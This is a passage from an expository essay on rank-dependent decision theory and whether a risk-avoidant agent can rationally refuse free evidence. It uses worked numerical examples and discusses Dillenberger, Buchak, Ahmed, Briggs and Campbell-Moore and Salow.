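Rhoda also refuses some evidence that could change what she does. In the earlier case where she was inclined to drill and the buyer offered only 0.5, the survey had a 0.4 chance of a negative result, after which she would have sold. A positive result would have raised her credence in oil to about 0.93. When she evaluates the survey stage by stage, it is worth 0.5 + 0.6² × (0.93² − 0.5), or about 0.634. Drilling without the survey is worth 0.64, so she refuses it, as she did when she judged it by its final outcomes.

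The effect grows as the news arrives in smaller pieces. Suppose Rhoda has a scratch card with ten fields, each with the same independent chance of hiding a prize of 1, and the card pays at most one prize. Her overall chance of winning is 0.5, so each field has a chance of about 0.067. If she learns only at the end whether she has won, the card is worth 0.25 to her. If she uncovers the fields one at a time and evaluates each as a separate stage, it is worth about 0.044. With a hundred fields and the same overall chance, it would be worth about 0.005. Dillenberger proves that, for a broad class of preferences, spreading out the news in the right way can bring the value of any lottery arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

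### All at once or in parts

Dillenberger says that an agent has a preference for one-shot resolution of uncertainty if she always likes a lottery at least as much when she learns its whole result at once as when she learns it in two stages. For example, a student might be impatient to know her exam grade and still prefer waiting for the final mark to hearing her score on each question separately.

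Some experiments suggest that people have this preference. In one that Dillenberger cites, by the economist Charles Bellemare and colleagues, participants chose how much to put into a risky investment for three periods and could not change the amount between draws. Those who knew they would hear the result of every draw invested significantly less than those who would hear only the final total. Since the amount was locked in, they could not have been worried about reacting badly to the news. An agent who cared only about the chances of each final total would have invested the same amount in either group.

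Dillenberger's main theorem connects this preference to Allais-type choices. Under the theorem, an agent who evaluates lotteries stage by stage has the preference if and only if she satisfies an axiom called negative certainty independence. Suppose she likes some lottery at least as much as a sure prize. The axiom requires that if she mixes both with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, she still likes the mixture containing the first lottery at least as much as the other mixture. Mixing can therefore make a sure prize less appealing relative to the lottery, but not more.

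An agent who evaluates a gamble in stages replaces each later lottery with a sure prize of equal value, then evaluates the mixture of those prizes. Under the axiom, mixing never hurts a lottery more than it hurts the equivalent sure prize, so the replacement never raises the value of the whole gamble. The agent therefore values news in two stages no more than news all at once.

Many Allais-type choices fit the axiom. In a well-known pair of questions, most people prefer a sure $3,000 to a 0.8 chance of $4,000, but prefer a 0.2 chance of $4,000 to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. The axiom rules out only the opposite pattern, which is choosing the 0.8 chance of $4,000 in the first question and the 0.25 chance of $3,000 in the second. In an experiment by the economist John Conlisk that Dillenberger cites, 119 of 236 participants violated expected utility theory on a pair of Allais questions, and only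 16 of those 119 did so in the opposite direction.

Rhoda violates this axiom as well as independence, because she prefers a 10/11 chance of 2,000 to a sure 1,000 but prefers L1 to L2. This reversal makes her refuse the news when she is sophisticated and welcome it when she evaluates stage by stage.

Dillenberger proves that among people with rank-dependent preferences, only expected utility maximizers satisfy the axiom everywhere, so the problem extends beyond r(p) = p². One of his examples uses Rhoda's risk function. She has an even chance of getting 1 or getting a gamble that pays 2 with a chance of about 0.71 and otherwise nothing. Since 0.71² is about 0.5, the gamble is worth 1 to her. If she first learns which of the two she will get, the whole prospect is worth 1, because both are worth 1. If she learns only the final prize, the prospect is worth about 0.85, so she would give up almost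 0.15 to learn the result in two stages.

Dillenberger also shows that an agent who has decisions to make, and who evaluates stage by stage, always likes perfect information at least as much as any other information if and only if she has the preference for one-shot resolution. She always likes having some information at least as much as having none if and only if she has the opposite preference, for learning in stages. Rhoda has neither preference in general, so she sometimes pays to avoid partial information and sometimes prefers it to perfect information.

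Some agents who violate expected utility theory do prefer to learn in stages. In the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, an agent compares each outcome of a lottery with the value of the lottery as a whole. She prefers to learn everything at once if she gives extra weight to outcomes below that value, and in stages if she gives extra weight to outcomes above it. In the second case, Dillenberger's result implies that she never refuses free evidence. Wakker's argument that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse does not apply to such an agent, because it assumes that she values hearing the news and then choosing exactly as much as the mixture it leads to.

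## Does refusing free evidence show that the agent is irrational?

Rhoda would give up as much as 9.9 utils to avoid hearing, for free, whether her ticket is among 1–11. A critic can turn this into a short argument against her decision theory:

1. A rational agent would never give anything up to avoid free evidence.
2. An REU maximizer would sometimes do so, unless her risk function is r(p) = p.
3. Therefore, an REU maximizer with any other risk function is not rational.

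The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks Rhoda is rational has to reject one of the premises. The second premise assumes that Rhoda chooses sophisticatedly. If she is resolute, she can listen to the news and take L1 anyway, so she never has to pay to stay ignorant. Someone who thinks that rational agents are sophisticated must instead reject the first premise and say that Rhoda is right to pay.

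### The case for always looking

Good's theorem establishes only that an expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse by looking, so it does not prove the first premise. Its proof assumes that an option's value is the average of its values given each piece of evidence, and Rhoda does not value options that way. A critic would first have to show that she should, and would then no longer need the theorem. The premise also has to be limited to evidence that is free in the strict sense, since even expected utility maximizers sometimes refuse evidence when a predictor is involved or when they doubt their own reasoning.

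Wakker hopes decision theorists will accept the premise as a requirement on any theory of rational choice. He knows that people often have good reasons for not wanting information, but he would include those reasons in the description of the decision, as drawbacks of the information. Someone who violates the independence axiom will sometimes refuse information even without such drawbacks, and will consider the refusal fully rational. Wakker thinks a theory of rational choice should not allow this.

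He admits that adding a cost for every apparent counterexample may look circular, so he allows readers to take his paper more as a proposal about how to use the basic terms of decision theory than as a real defence of the axiom. On that reading, the first premise is a convention about how to describe decisions, so it cannot show that Rhoda has made a mistake. Her example also rules out a hidden cost, since it stipulates that the news changes neither her utilities nor her ability to update correctly.

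A critic therefore has to say what is wrong with Rhoda's refusal without assuming the independence axiom. One charge is that she fails to trust her own better-informed judgement. Another is that she ends up with less than she could have had.

### Whose verdict on the news counts?

Buchak defends the refusal as a response to the risk of misleading evidence. Listening has the same results for Rhoda as choosing L2 now, so if a concern about ticket 1 justifies preferring L1 to L2, it seems to justify not listening as well. The defence is therefore exactly as strong as the case for the Allais preferences, which many people have.

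But the two cases differ in one respect. If Rhoda took L2 now, she would choose with the information she already has, whereas if she listens, she will choose later with that information and more. She expects to reason correctly, and her utilities and risk function will not change. People usually want their better-informed selves to decide for them, but Rhoda would pay to prevent it.

In passages that Ahmed quotes from her book, Buchak says that Rhoda finds nothing wrong with her later self, who will have the right preferences for someone in that position. Rhoda's present preferences are also right for her current position. She has no third standpoint from which to judge between them, and "there is no fact of the matter about which perspective is better", apart from how things actually are. The earlier preference would have served her better if she holds ticket 1, and the later one if she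 holds any of tickets 2–11.

Ahmed objects that Rhoda can foresee changing her view of hearing the news, whichever answer she gets. Beforehand, she thinks that hearing it would be a bad way to pursue her goals. After a "yes", she would be glad to have heard it, because otherwise she would have taken L1. After a "no", she would not mind having heard it. Ahmed calls this shift "entirely irrational", because she would learn only whether her ticket is among 1–11, and he doesn't see how that could change her mind about whether the same information is worth acting on. He concludes that she must expect to be making some sort of mistake after at least one of the two answers.

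That conclusion does not quite follow, because Rhoda's later self makes no mistake by the standards of REU theory when she takes L2 after a "yes". L2 is then the right choice for anyone with her credences, utilities and risk function. The theory also allows for disagreement without error in other cases, since two people with the same credences and utilities may rank gambles differently if their attitudes to risk differ.

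Ahmed's objection is still serious, because Rhoda and her later self have the same attitude to risk and differ only in that her later self knows more. For an expected utility maximizer, this difference could never lead to a conflict, because after each answer she will want to choose what she now wants herself to choose if she gets that answer. Rhoda has to accept that she may have no reason to defer to a well-reasoned judgement based on more information. Many people will find this harder to accept than a ban on the Allais preferences. A defender of REU theory can reply that the ban and the demand for deference are almost the same requirement. As Wakker says, agreement between earlier and later preferences is more or less equivalent to independence.

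### Better whatever the answer

Ahmed strengthens the conflict by adding 1 util to the risky option, L2, on every ticket. Suppose Rhoda must choose between L1 and this sweetened L2. If she learned that her ticket was among 1–11, the sweetened L2 would be worth about 1,654 to her and L1 would be worth 1,000. If she learned that it was not, the sweetened L2 would be worth 1,001 and L1 would still be worth 1,000. She would therefore prefer the sweetened L2 whatever she learned. Yet before she learns anything, the sweetened L2 is worth only 991.1 to her, so she prefers L1.

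This violates a principle that Ahmed calls event-wise dominance. According to this principle, if exactly one of a set of events must occur, and an agent would prefer one option to another given each of them, she should prefer that option now. Ahmed reports that Buchak accepts the principle only when each event is a single state, specific enough to settle what every option pays. In Rhoda's case, the states are the individual tickets. The sweetened L2 pays 999 less than L1 on ticket 1, so it isn't better in every state. Grouping ticket 1 with tickets 2–11 hides this loss.

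Ahmed thinks the reasons for accepting dominance are also reasons for accepting the stronger principle. He imagines someone who prefers one lottery ticket, X, to another, Y. A fair coin will be tossed, and she can choose whether to get X or Y if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets some other prize, Z, whichever she chose. Ahmed finds it obvious that she should choose X, whatever her reason for preferring it.

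Rhoda may choose Y. Let X be a 3/4 chance of 2,000, which is worth 0.75² × 2,000 = 1,125 to her, and let Y and Z both be a sure 1,000. She prefers X to Y. But if she chooses X for heads, she has a 1/8 chance of getting nothing, a 1/2 chance of 1,000 and a 3/8 chance of 2,000:

REU(X if heads, Z if tails) = 0.875² × 1,000 + 0.375² × 1,000 ≈ 906

If she chooses Y for heads, she gets 1,000 however the coin lands, so she prefers Y. Defenders of REU theory can explain this preference by pointing out that X would remove that guarantee. Whether this is a good reason depends on whether X has a value of its own that stays the same when X is part of a larger gamble.

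Ahmed also describes an informant who charges a small fee to tell the agent which event has occurred. The argument, applied to Rhoda's choice between L1 and the sweetened L2, is that she would take the sweetened L2 whatever the informant told her, so she may as well save the fee and take it now. An REU maximizer rejects the last step, because a risk that would be worth taking after either answer may not be worth taking before she has an answer. Ahmed accepts that this position is consistent, but he thinks it only shows where the two sides disagree, not what is wrong with the argument.

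### What part of a gamble is worth

The philosopher Rachael Briggs criticizes REU theory because, for an agent like Rhoda, the parts of an option have no stable value. The sweetened L2 pays 1 on ticket 1, 2,001 on tickets 2–11 and 1,001 on tickets 12–100. To find out what the first eleven tickets contribute, replace their prizes with a single amount x that leaves the value of the whole lottery unchanged. If x is below 1,001, the worst outcome is now x, and Rhoda has a 0.89 chance of getting 1,001:

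x + 0.89² × (1,001 − x) = 991.1

The solution is x ≈ 953. Before the news, Rhoda values this part of the lottery the same as a sure 953 on those tickets, which is less than the 1,000 that L1 pays on them. If she learns that her ticket is among 1–11, only this part remains, and it is worth 1 + (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,654, to her. That is more than the 1,000 from L1, so she switches.

The same eleven prizes also change in value, without any news, when the prizes on the other tickets change:

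| Prize on tickets 12–100 | Sure amount that could replace the prizes on tickets 1–11 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,654 |
| 1,001 | 953 |
| 2,001 | 1,810 |

An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would answer about 1,819 in every row, because for her the other tickets would make no difference.

One could object that someone who values the same thing differently in different surroundings has inconsistent values. Buchak replies that this begs the question. The objection assumes that X must keep its value when it becomes a prize on a coin toss, which she denies. In her theory, outcomes and whole options have fixed values, but a part of an option has no value apart from the whole. Its contribution depends on features of the whole, such as how bad the worst case is.

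Briggs's own complaint is more practical. People simplify decisions by treating a group of possibilities as one, and Rhoda often cannot do this. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain a dubious additive. An expected utility maximizer can replace all the cursed possibilities with their average and ignore the details. Briggs argues that Rhoda cannot, because the weight she gives each possibility depends on how it ranks among the others.

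Buchak shows that this is only partly right. Rhoda can treat a group of possibilities separately if no outcome outside the group falls between its best and worst outcomes. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so she can consider the two cases separately. (If she divides the possibilities into more than two groups, she must also keep the probability of each group fixed.) But she cannot separate yogurts with toppings from those without, because each group contains both cursed and uncursed ones. Buchak thinks a sensible person would approach the decision this way, considering the curse first and the topping second.

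The same distinction applies to the table. The first eleven tickets are worth 1,654 as long as all the other tickets pay 1 or less, and 1,810 as long as they all pay 2,001 or more. When the other tickets pay an amount in between, the value of the first eleven depends on that amount, and it is 953 if the others pay 1,001. The news Rhoda refuses divides L2 in this last way, since the 1,000 on tickets 12–100 lies between the 0 and the 2,000 on the others. But the news about ticket 1, which she would pay to hear, separates the worst outcome from all the better ones.

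### Was the better outcome available?

The other charge against Rhoda is that her refusal leaves her worse off. Suppose again that she gets a bonus of 1 util for listening to the news. Sophisticated Rhoda declines and gets 1,000, although listening and then taking L1 would have given her 1,001 on every ticket. Briggs concludes that she chooses a dominated strategy, which is irrational both because it is worse by her own standards and because it defeats the aim of choosing the act with the best consequences.

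In Ahmed's version of the example, Alice maximizes expected utility and Bob maximizes REU, and both initially prefer the safe option. Bob pays $1 to avoid the news. Alice doesn't, and ends up $1 better off than Bob whatever happens. This was predictable from Alice's and Bob's decision theories.

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when another available strategy is better in every state. But she denies that sweetened L1, the result of listening and then taking L1, is available to sophisticated Rhoda. When Rhoda decides whether to listen, she cannot yet choose L1, and she knows that she will choose L2 if the answer is yes. When the time comes to choose between the lotteries, she has already declined the bonus, so she cannot choose sweetened L1 then either. Briggs replies that a strategy can be available even if the agent can never choose all of it at once. Rhoda can listen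 now and can take L1 later, and if she did both she would have sweetened L1.

#### One agent or several

Buchak answers that the reasons for choosing sophisticatedly are also reasons for counting only what is available at a time. She contrasts two views of what an agent is. On the time-slice view, a person is a series of selves, each of which decides for itself. Rhoda can influence her later self as she might influence someone else, by offering rewards, removing options or encouraging respect for earlier wishes, but she cannot choose for that self. So it makes sense for her to treat her later choice as a fact to plan around, as sophisticated choice requires.

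On the other view, which Buchak calls holistic, the agent is the whole person over time, and she chooses courses of action. Sweetened L1 is then available, but Rhoda has no reason to treat her later choice as fixed while she deliberates. She should choose the best course of action and carry it out, as resolute Rhoda does when she listens and collects the bonus.

Briggs's objection combines parts of both views. It relies on treating Rhoda's later choice as fixed when she decides whether to listen, but as open when someone asks what she could have had. Buchak thinks a critic should explain why anyone should accept this combination.

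Ahmed argues that being able to predict a choice does not make the alternatives unavailable. If God knows what Bob will do, Bob still has a choice, and the same is true if Bob knows it himself. Sophisticated choosers ignore certain outcomes because those outcomes will not occur, but it doesn't follow that the outcomes could not occur. Ahmed says that an act is available in the relevant sense if, roughly, the agent would have done it had she wanted to.

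This test has no clear result in Rhoda's case. At the start she wants to listen and then take L1, because she ranks that plan highest, but she would not carry it out. She would do so only if she also wanted to take L1 after hearing a "yes". The plan passes if the test requires only that she would take each step if she wanted to at the time. It fails if the test requires that wanting the whole plan at the start be enough to make her carry it out. The first reading suits someone who sees Rhoda as a single agent throughout, and the second suits someone who sees her as a series of selves, so the test cannot settle which view is right.

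#### Two players in a poor equilibrium

To explain how sophisticated Rhoda can be rational and still do badly, Buchak imagines that two different people make the two decisions. They have the same preferences about outcomes and lotteries, but only the second knows that the ticket is among 1–11. In each cell of this table, the first number is the value of the result to the earlier player and the second is its value to the later one:

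| | Later player would take L1 | Later player would take L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier player listens | 1,001 and 1,001 | 991.1 and 1,654 |
| Earlier player declines and takes L1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

If the earlier player listens, the later player will take L2, which is worth 1,654 to her. The earlier player foresees this and refuses to listen. Both players then value the result at 1,000, although both would have preferred sweetened L1. Similarly, a lender may refuse a loan that would have benefited both sides, because the borrower would have no reason to repay it.

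On the standard view in game theory, neither player is irrational, even though the result is unfortunate, because each does the best she can given what the other will do. Buchak says the same of Rhoda's time-slices. If the norms of rationality apply only to an agent at a single time, no one is irrational in the way Briggs describes.

A minority of theorists, including McClennen, think players in such a position should agree on the better pair of acts and each do their part. But if rationality requires this of separate people, it also requires Rhoda's time-slices to choose resolutely, and she gets the bonus. Gauthier rejects the comparison between people and time-slices. He thinks other people's concerns always deserve to be taken seriously, whereas a person's own past concerns may stop mattering once she no longer holds them.

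The comparison with a lender and a borrower is imperfect in a way that helps the critics. The lender and the borrower want different people to have the money, but Rhoda's two selves share an attitude to risk and want the same person to get the best prize. Two expected utility maximizers with the same utilities would never oppose each other in this way if the second knew everything the first knew and had updated correctly. A critic can therefore grant that neither of Rhoda's selves makes a mistake and still object to REU theory because it makes them opponents.

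Buchak considers a similar complaint, that it is irrational to have preferences that force an agent to be sophisticated or resolute. She replies that Rhoda's preferences would be worse by Rhoda's own standards only if Rhoda had to act on them naively, which she doesn't. But Buchak accepts a drawback of her theory, which is that its followers cannot combine sophisticated choice with the claim that the norms of rationality apply to a person over time. She leaves open which of the two they should give up, though she suggests that resolute choice may be the better option for anyone who thinks that a person's time-slices have a unity that separate people lack.

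### What resolute choice costs

Resolute choice keeps Rhoda from paying to avoid evidence, but *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* argues that it also removes much of what made REU theory attractive. The paper starts from a story by the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

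REU theory seems to explain this well. If the colleague values every dollar equally and has Rhoda's risk function, a single bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25 to him, while a hundred of them are worth about 4,005. He would accept a series of just three. But a resolute agent ranks plans for everything she expects to face. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* argues that if she expects many small risks over her life, she should evaluate them together and accept nearly every one that an expected utility maximizer would. She will then no longer show the everyday caution that the theory was meant to justify.

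The same reasoning applies to Rhoda's lotteries. Suppose she expects to choose between L1 and L2 three times, with a separate draw each time. Taking L1 every time is worth 3,000 to her. Taking L2 every time is worth about 3,023, because if she loses one lottery, she will probably win something in the others. She now prefers to take L2 every time, and hearing whether her ticket is among 1–11 would not make her abandon that plan. If she were resolute and considered enough future choices together, she would rarely have to ignore what she learned, but she would also rarely choose differently from an expected utility maximizer.

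She could instead consider each choice on its own, as Samuelson's colleague did. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* replies that the theory's recommendations would then depend on how she happened to divide up her decisions, and her risk function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

### Faith as a refusal to wait

Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, accepts that refusing free evidence can be rational and uses this to defend faith, both in God and in other people. In her account, someone who has faith in a claim performs an act that is better than some alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false, and prefers to commit to the act before seeing further evidence rather than wait for the evidence and then decide. For example, suppose a man finds an envelope that he knows contains evidence about whether his wife has been unfaithful. He shows a lack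 of faith if he opens it to decide what to do.

Buchak argues that an expected utility maximizer can rationally prefer to commit without seeking more evidence if she would lose more by waiting than she would gain from the evidence. For example, a friend may be available to hear a secret only today, or a couple may lose a day of married life for every day they hesitate. If the evidence is free, an expected utility maximizer can at most be indifferent between committing now and looking at the evidence first. A risk-avoidant REU maximizer can strictly prefer to commit even then, and Buchak says that in some cases rationality requires her to.

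Buchak gives an example with utilities of 10 if the act succeeds, 0 if it fails and 1 for the safe alternative. Suppose Rhoda is deciding whether to tell a friend a secret, and her credence that the friend will keep it is 0.9. Telling is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to her. She could first ask a third party, who has a 0.1 chance of giving a bad report. A bad report would lower her credence to 0.3. Telling would then be worth only 0.9, so she would keep the secret to herself. If she asks, she has a 0.03 chance of 0, a 0.1 chance of 1 and a 0.87 chance of 10:

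REU(asking first) = 0.97² × 1 + 0.87² × 9 ≈ 7.75

Rhoda would give up about 0.35 to commit to telling her friend without asking. An expected utility maximizer would tell the friend even after a bad report, since 0.3 × 10 is more than 1, and so wouldn't mind asking. If a bad report were more conclusive and lowered Rhoda's credence to 0.05, asking would be worth about 8.20 and she would ask. Buchak's defence therefore applies only to faith in claims that already have strong support, and only when the evidence against them would be inconclusive.

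Her definition allows a person of faith to look at evidence for other reasons. A Christian who goes to church every week may search the historical record for evidence to convince other people, as long as what he finds will not decide whether he goes. In *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence*, Buchak adds that faith requires a person to keep her commitment even when counter-evidence arrives. This requirement is easier to understand if the person is resolute. Sophisticated Rhoda avoids the third party because she knows she would act on a bad report. If she could rely on herself to keep her commitment, she could hear the report and tell her friend anyway.

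Most of Buchak's critics on this subject deny that faith requires refusing to look at evidence. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2020), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, argue that a man can be committed to his marriage without being committed to it whatever the evidence shows. Opening the envelope might even express his faith, if he expects the contents to vindicate his wife. He can also have the benefits of a lasting commitment while remaining open to evidence that would end it. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan agree that faith has to be resilient, but point out that it also has to survive challenges unrelated to evidence, such as exhaustion or a loss of feeling.

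Dormandy, in *Evidence-Seeking as an Expression of Faith*, offers a counterexample based on the biblical Job, who looks for evidence to decide whether to worship God. Dormandy considers this an expression of great faith, and denies that Job's faith would have been more praiseworthy if he had not looked. If these critics are right, Buchak has misdescribed faith, but it may still be rational for a cautious person to refuse free evidence.

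In an online symposium on Buchak's paper, Goldberg asks whether anyone who knows that well-informed people persistently disagree about religion can have the high credence that the defence requires. Dougherty agrees that it can be rational to ignore evidence in cases like the husband's, but thinks that standard decision theory explains why. Someone who loves his wife would consider it terrible to abandon her when others accuse her, and much less bad to look foolish for having trusted her. On this account, his utilities explain his refusal without any special attitude to risk. If he regards opening the envelope as disloyal in itself, the evidence is not free, and even someone who accepts the first premise of the argument against Rhoda can approve of his leaving the envelope closed.

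## Does the pursuit of truth still require looking at the evidence?

Even people who accept Rhoda's reasons for refusing evidence may feel that something is wrong with her refusal. Buchak suggests that both reactions could be right, because evidence can help someone act well and can also help her believe what is true. Rhoda's refusal may be practically rational, because of what the news might lead her to do, but still be a failing in the pursuit of true belief (an epistemic failing).

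This would soften the objection to REU theory. A defender could agree that refusing free, relevant information is unreasonable, but say that the critics have mistaken an epistemic fault for a practical one. Buchak argues that practical and epistemic goals can conflict even for someone with unlimited time and resources, because of the nature of rational action.

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this retreat fails. They say that if risk-avoidant REU maximizers are rational, then avoiding free evidence can be the right choice even for someone who cares only about the truth. They treat closeness to the truth as another kind of utility, so they need a way to measure it.

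### Scoring a credence

An accuracy measure scores how close a credence in a proposition is to the proposition's truth value. Let x be the credence in a proposition X, and let v be 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. The simplest measure is −|v − x|, the negative of the distance between v and x, so higher scores are better.

This measure has the odd consequence that someone can expect to become more accurate by becoming certain, without learning anything new. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.65. She expects a credence of x to score −0.65(1 − x) − 0.35x, or −0.65 + 0.3x, which is highest when x is 1, meaning she is certain of rain.

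The Brier score, −(v − x)², avoids this by squaring the distance. The same person now expects a credence of x to score −0.65(1 − x)² − 0.35x², which is highest when x is 0.65, where it equals −0.2275. A measure is called strictly proper if, whatever credence an agent has, she expects it to score better than any other particular number would.

Campbell-Moore and Salow say that such an agent regards her own credence as "the best shot at the truth". They give two reasons why rational agents must do so. Someone who thinks a different credence would be more accurate is in conflict with herself, much like someone who believes a contradiction. She also has a reason to change her mind without any new evidence.

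### Oddie's theorem

In *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, Oddie (1997) asked why anyone should perform an experiment when nothing practical depends on the result. The answer is an epistemic counterpart of Good's theorem. Suppose an agent will learn which member of a partition is true and will conditionalize on it. If her accuracy measure is strictly proper, she never expects looking to make her less accurate, and she expects it to make her more accurate if the evidence might change her credence.

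Suppose someone has credence 0.65 in X and 0.5 in E, and she can find out whether E is true. Her credence in X will rise to 0.7 if E is true and fall to 0.6 if it is false. By the Brier score, her expected accuracy will be −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21 in the first case and −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 in the second. The average is −0.225, slightly better than the −0.2275 she expects without looking.

The proof is like Good's, with credences in place of options. After either answer, she will expect her new credence to be more accurate than 0.65. The expected accuracy of 0.65 is the average of its expected accuracy given each answer, so looking has higher expected accuracy overall.

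Pettigrew explains that this is compatible with the requirement that she prefer her own credence to any other. Looking gives her different credences in different states of the world, not the same other credence in all of them, and strict propriety allows her to prefer looking.

True evidence can make a person's credences less accurate. In Pettigrew's example, someone has a credence of 0.1 that it is sunny, 0.4 that it is windy and 0.5 that it is rainy. It is in fact sunny, and she learns that it is sunny or windy. Her credence in sun rises to 0.2, but her credence in wind rises to 0.8, so her Brier score gets worse. Oddie's theorem guarantees only that, for an expected utility maximizer, the chance of becoming more accurate outweighs this risk.

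### A measure for Rhoda

Rhoda judges possible scores as she judges prizes, by applying r(p) = p² to the chance of each improvement. If her accuracy is measured by the Brier score, she will want to abandon her credences even without new evidence. Suppose her credence in X is 0.65. It scores −0.4225 if X is false and −0.1225 if X is true. She values that prospect at −0.4225 + 0.65² × 0.3, or about −0.296. A credence of 0.5 would score −0.25 either way, so she would prefer it.

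A higher credence only delays the problem. From 0.9, Rhoda would want to move to 0.81, from there to about 0.66, and from there to 0.5. Campbell-Moore and Salow conclude that she needs a different measure, one by which her own credence always has the highest REU. They call such a measure strictly r-proper. For Rhoda's risk function, they use an adjusted Brier score:

A(x, v) = −(v − x)² / max(x, 1 − x)

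For a credence x of at least 0.5, this gives −x if X is false and −(1 − x)²/x if X is true. If Rhoda's credence in X is c, a credence of x is therefore worth −x + c²(2 − 1/x) to her. The slope of this expression, −1 + c²/x², is zero when x = c, so if c is at least 0.5 she considers her own credence best. Its value to her is −2c(1 − c), which is −0.455 when c is 0.65.

### Evidence that makes her worse off

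Campbell-Moore and Salow's main example is the case in which a credence of 0.65 will move to 0.7 or 0.6 with equal chance. By the adjusted Brier score, the results are as follows:

| | E true, X false | E false, X false | E false, X true | E true, X true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in this state | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Score without looking | −0.650 | −0.650 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Score after looking | −0.700 | −0.600 | −0.267 | −0.129 |
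| Rhoda's weight for this state | 0.2775 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1225 |

The states run from the worst score after looking to the best, so the value of looking is:

REU(looking) = −0.700 + 0.85² × 0.100 + 0.65² × 0.333 + 0.35² × 0.138 ≈ −0.470

This is less than −0.455, so Rhoda should avoid the evidence if she cares only about how accurate her credence in X will be.

Looking would mislead Rhoda in two of the four states. If E is true and X is false, it makes her more confident of a falsehood, and if E is false and X is true, it makes her less confident of a truth. Under her weighting, these losses come to about 0.037 and the gains in the other two states to about 0.022. The best state matters most for this result, since she has a credence of 0.35 in it but gives it a weight of only 0.1225.

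The adjustment to the Brier score doesn't cause the refusal. Rhoda would also avoid the evidence under the ordinary Brier score, where looking is worth about −0.303 to her and keeping her credence is worth −0.296.

### The general result

Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such cases exist for every risk function that is differentiable (smooth enough to have a slope everywhere) and gives each chance between 0 and 1 a weight below its probability. For any such function, there is a set of credences for which avoiding free evidence has a higher REU than gathering it, on every accuracy measure that meets three conditions:

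- Moving a credence closer to the truth never lowers its score.
- The measure treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, so a credence of 0.7 in a truth scores the same as a credence of 0.3 in a falsehood.
- The measure is strictly r-proper for the agent's risk function.

The idea of the proof is to compare looking with a third policy, which is to adopt a credence of 0.7 whatever the answer. For Rhoda, it goes as follows:

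1. Her present credence is 0.65 and the measure is strictly r-proper, so keeping 0.65 is better than adopting 0.7 whatever the answer.

2. Looking differs from adopting 0.7 only if E is false, when looking would give her a credence of 0.6.

3. If E is false, X may be true or false, and she gives each of these two states a weight of 0.3. The state in which X is true therefore has half of their combined weight.

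4. If her credence in X were 0.7, she would give X a weight of 0.7² = 0.49, and r-propriety implies that she would prefer 0.7 to 0.6. Half is slightly more than 0.49, and extra weight on X being true can only favour the higher credence. So she would now prefer to have 0.7 rather than 0.6 if E is false.

5. Looking is therefore worse than adopting 0.7 whatever the answer, which is worse than keeping 0.65.

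Step 4 may seem strange, because the falsity of E is evidence against X. The step reflects the same conflict between earlier and later weights as in Rhoda's lotteries. Once she has learned E is false, she will give X a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and consider 0.6 the best credence. But that response looks like a mistake according to the weights she has beforehand.

The numbers 0.65, 0.7 and 0.6 may not work for other risk functions, but Campbell-Moore and Salow show that for each one, some numbers do. One can find such numbers by choosing two possible later credences that are close together and making one of the answers almost certain.

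### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Rhoda's practical refusals don't imply this result, because we can't turn her lottery into an epistemic example just by calling its prizes degrees of accuracy. In a practical example, we can choose her credences and the prizes separately. But if the prizes are degrees of accuracy, they are determined by her later credences, which are determined by her present ones.

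The two kinds of refusal also concern different evidence. The table below shows what looking is worth to Rhoda, by the adjusted Brier score, if her credence is 0.65 and looking is equally likely to raise or lower it by the same amount. Not looking is always worth −0.455.

| Credence after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|
| 0.66 or 0.64 | −0.458 |
| 0.70 or 0.60 | −0.470 |
| 0.80 or 0.50 | −0.485 |
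| 0.85 or 0.45 | −0.442 |
| 0.90 or 0.40 | −0.390 |
| 1 or 0.30 | −0.255 |

She avoids weak evidence and welcomes strong evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that she avoids evidence whenever it would change her credence by a small enough amount, unless her credence is exactly 0.5. At 0.5 she may welcome even weak evidence. For example, if the evidence would move her credence to 0.55 or 0.45 with equal chance, looking is worth −0.495 to her and not looking is worth −0.5.

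Practical refusal, by contrast, requires evidence strong enough to change what the agent does. Epistemic refusal has no such lower limit, because any relevant evidence changes her credence. Suppose Rhoda can sell her land for 0.7, her credence in oil is 0.65, and a free survey would move that credence to 0.7 or 0.6. She would sell whatever the survey showed, so in practical terms she is indifferent to it, but if she cares only about the accuracy of her credence in oil, she should avoid it.

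Sometimes the practical and epistemic verdicts differ in the way Buchak suggested. Hearing whether her ticket is among 1–11 is bad for Rhoda in practice, because she would switch to L2, but it would greatly improve her credence that she holds one of tickets 2–11. By the adjusted Brier score, hearing the news is worth about −0.02 and not hearing it −0.18. In this case, a defender of REU theory can say that Rhoda has an epistemic reason to listen and a practical reason not to.

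By contrast, the pursuit of accuracy doesn't require her to accept her first oil survey, which she refused for practical reasons. The survey would have moved her credence in oil from 0.58 to either 0.9 or 0.5. By the adjusted Brier score, having it is worth −0.500 and not having it about −0.487. Buchak's suggestion therefore cannot explain what is wrong with refusing evidence in every case where a critic might object.

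### Is accuracy the right aim?

Campbell-Moore and Salow assume that epistemic standards apply to actions such as gathering evidence. Some philosophers doubt this. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* quotes Thomas Kelly's view that reasons to run an experiment are instrumental, and that epistemic rationality concerns only what to believe once the results are in. But if Kelly is right, there is no epistemic duty to gather evidence, so Buchak's fallback position still fails.

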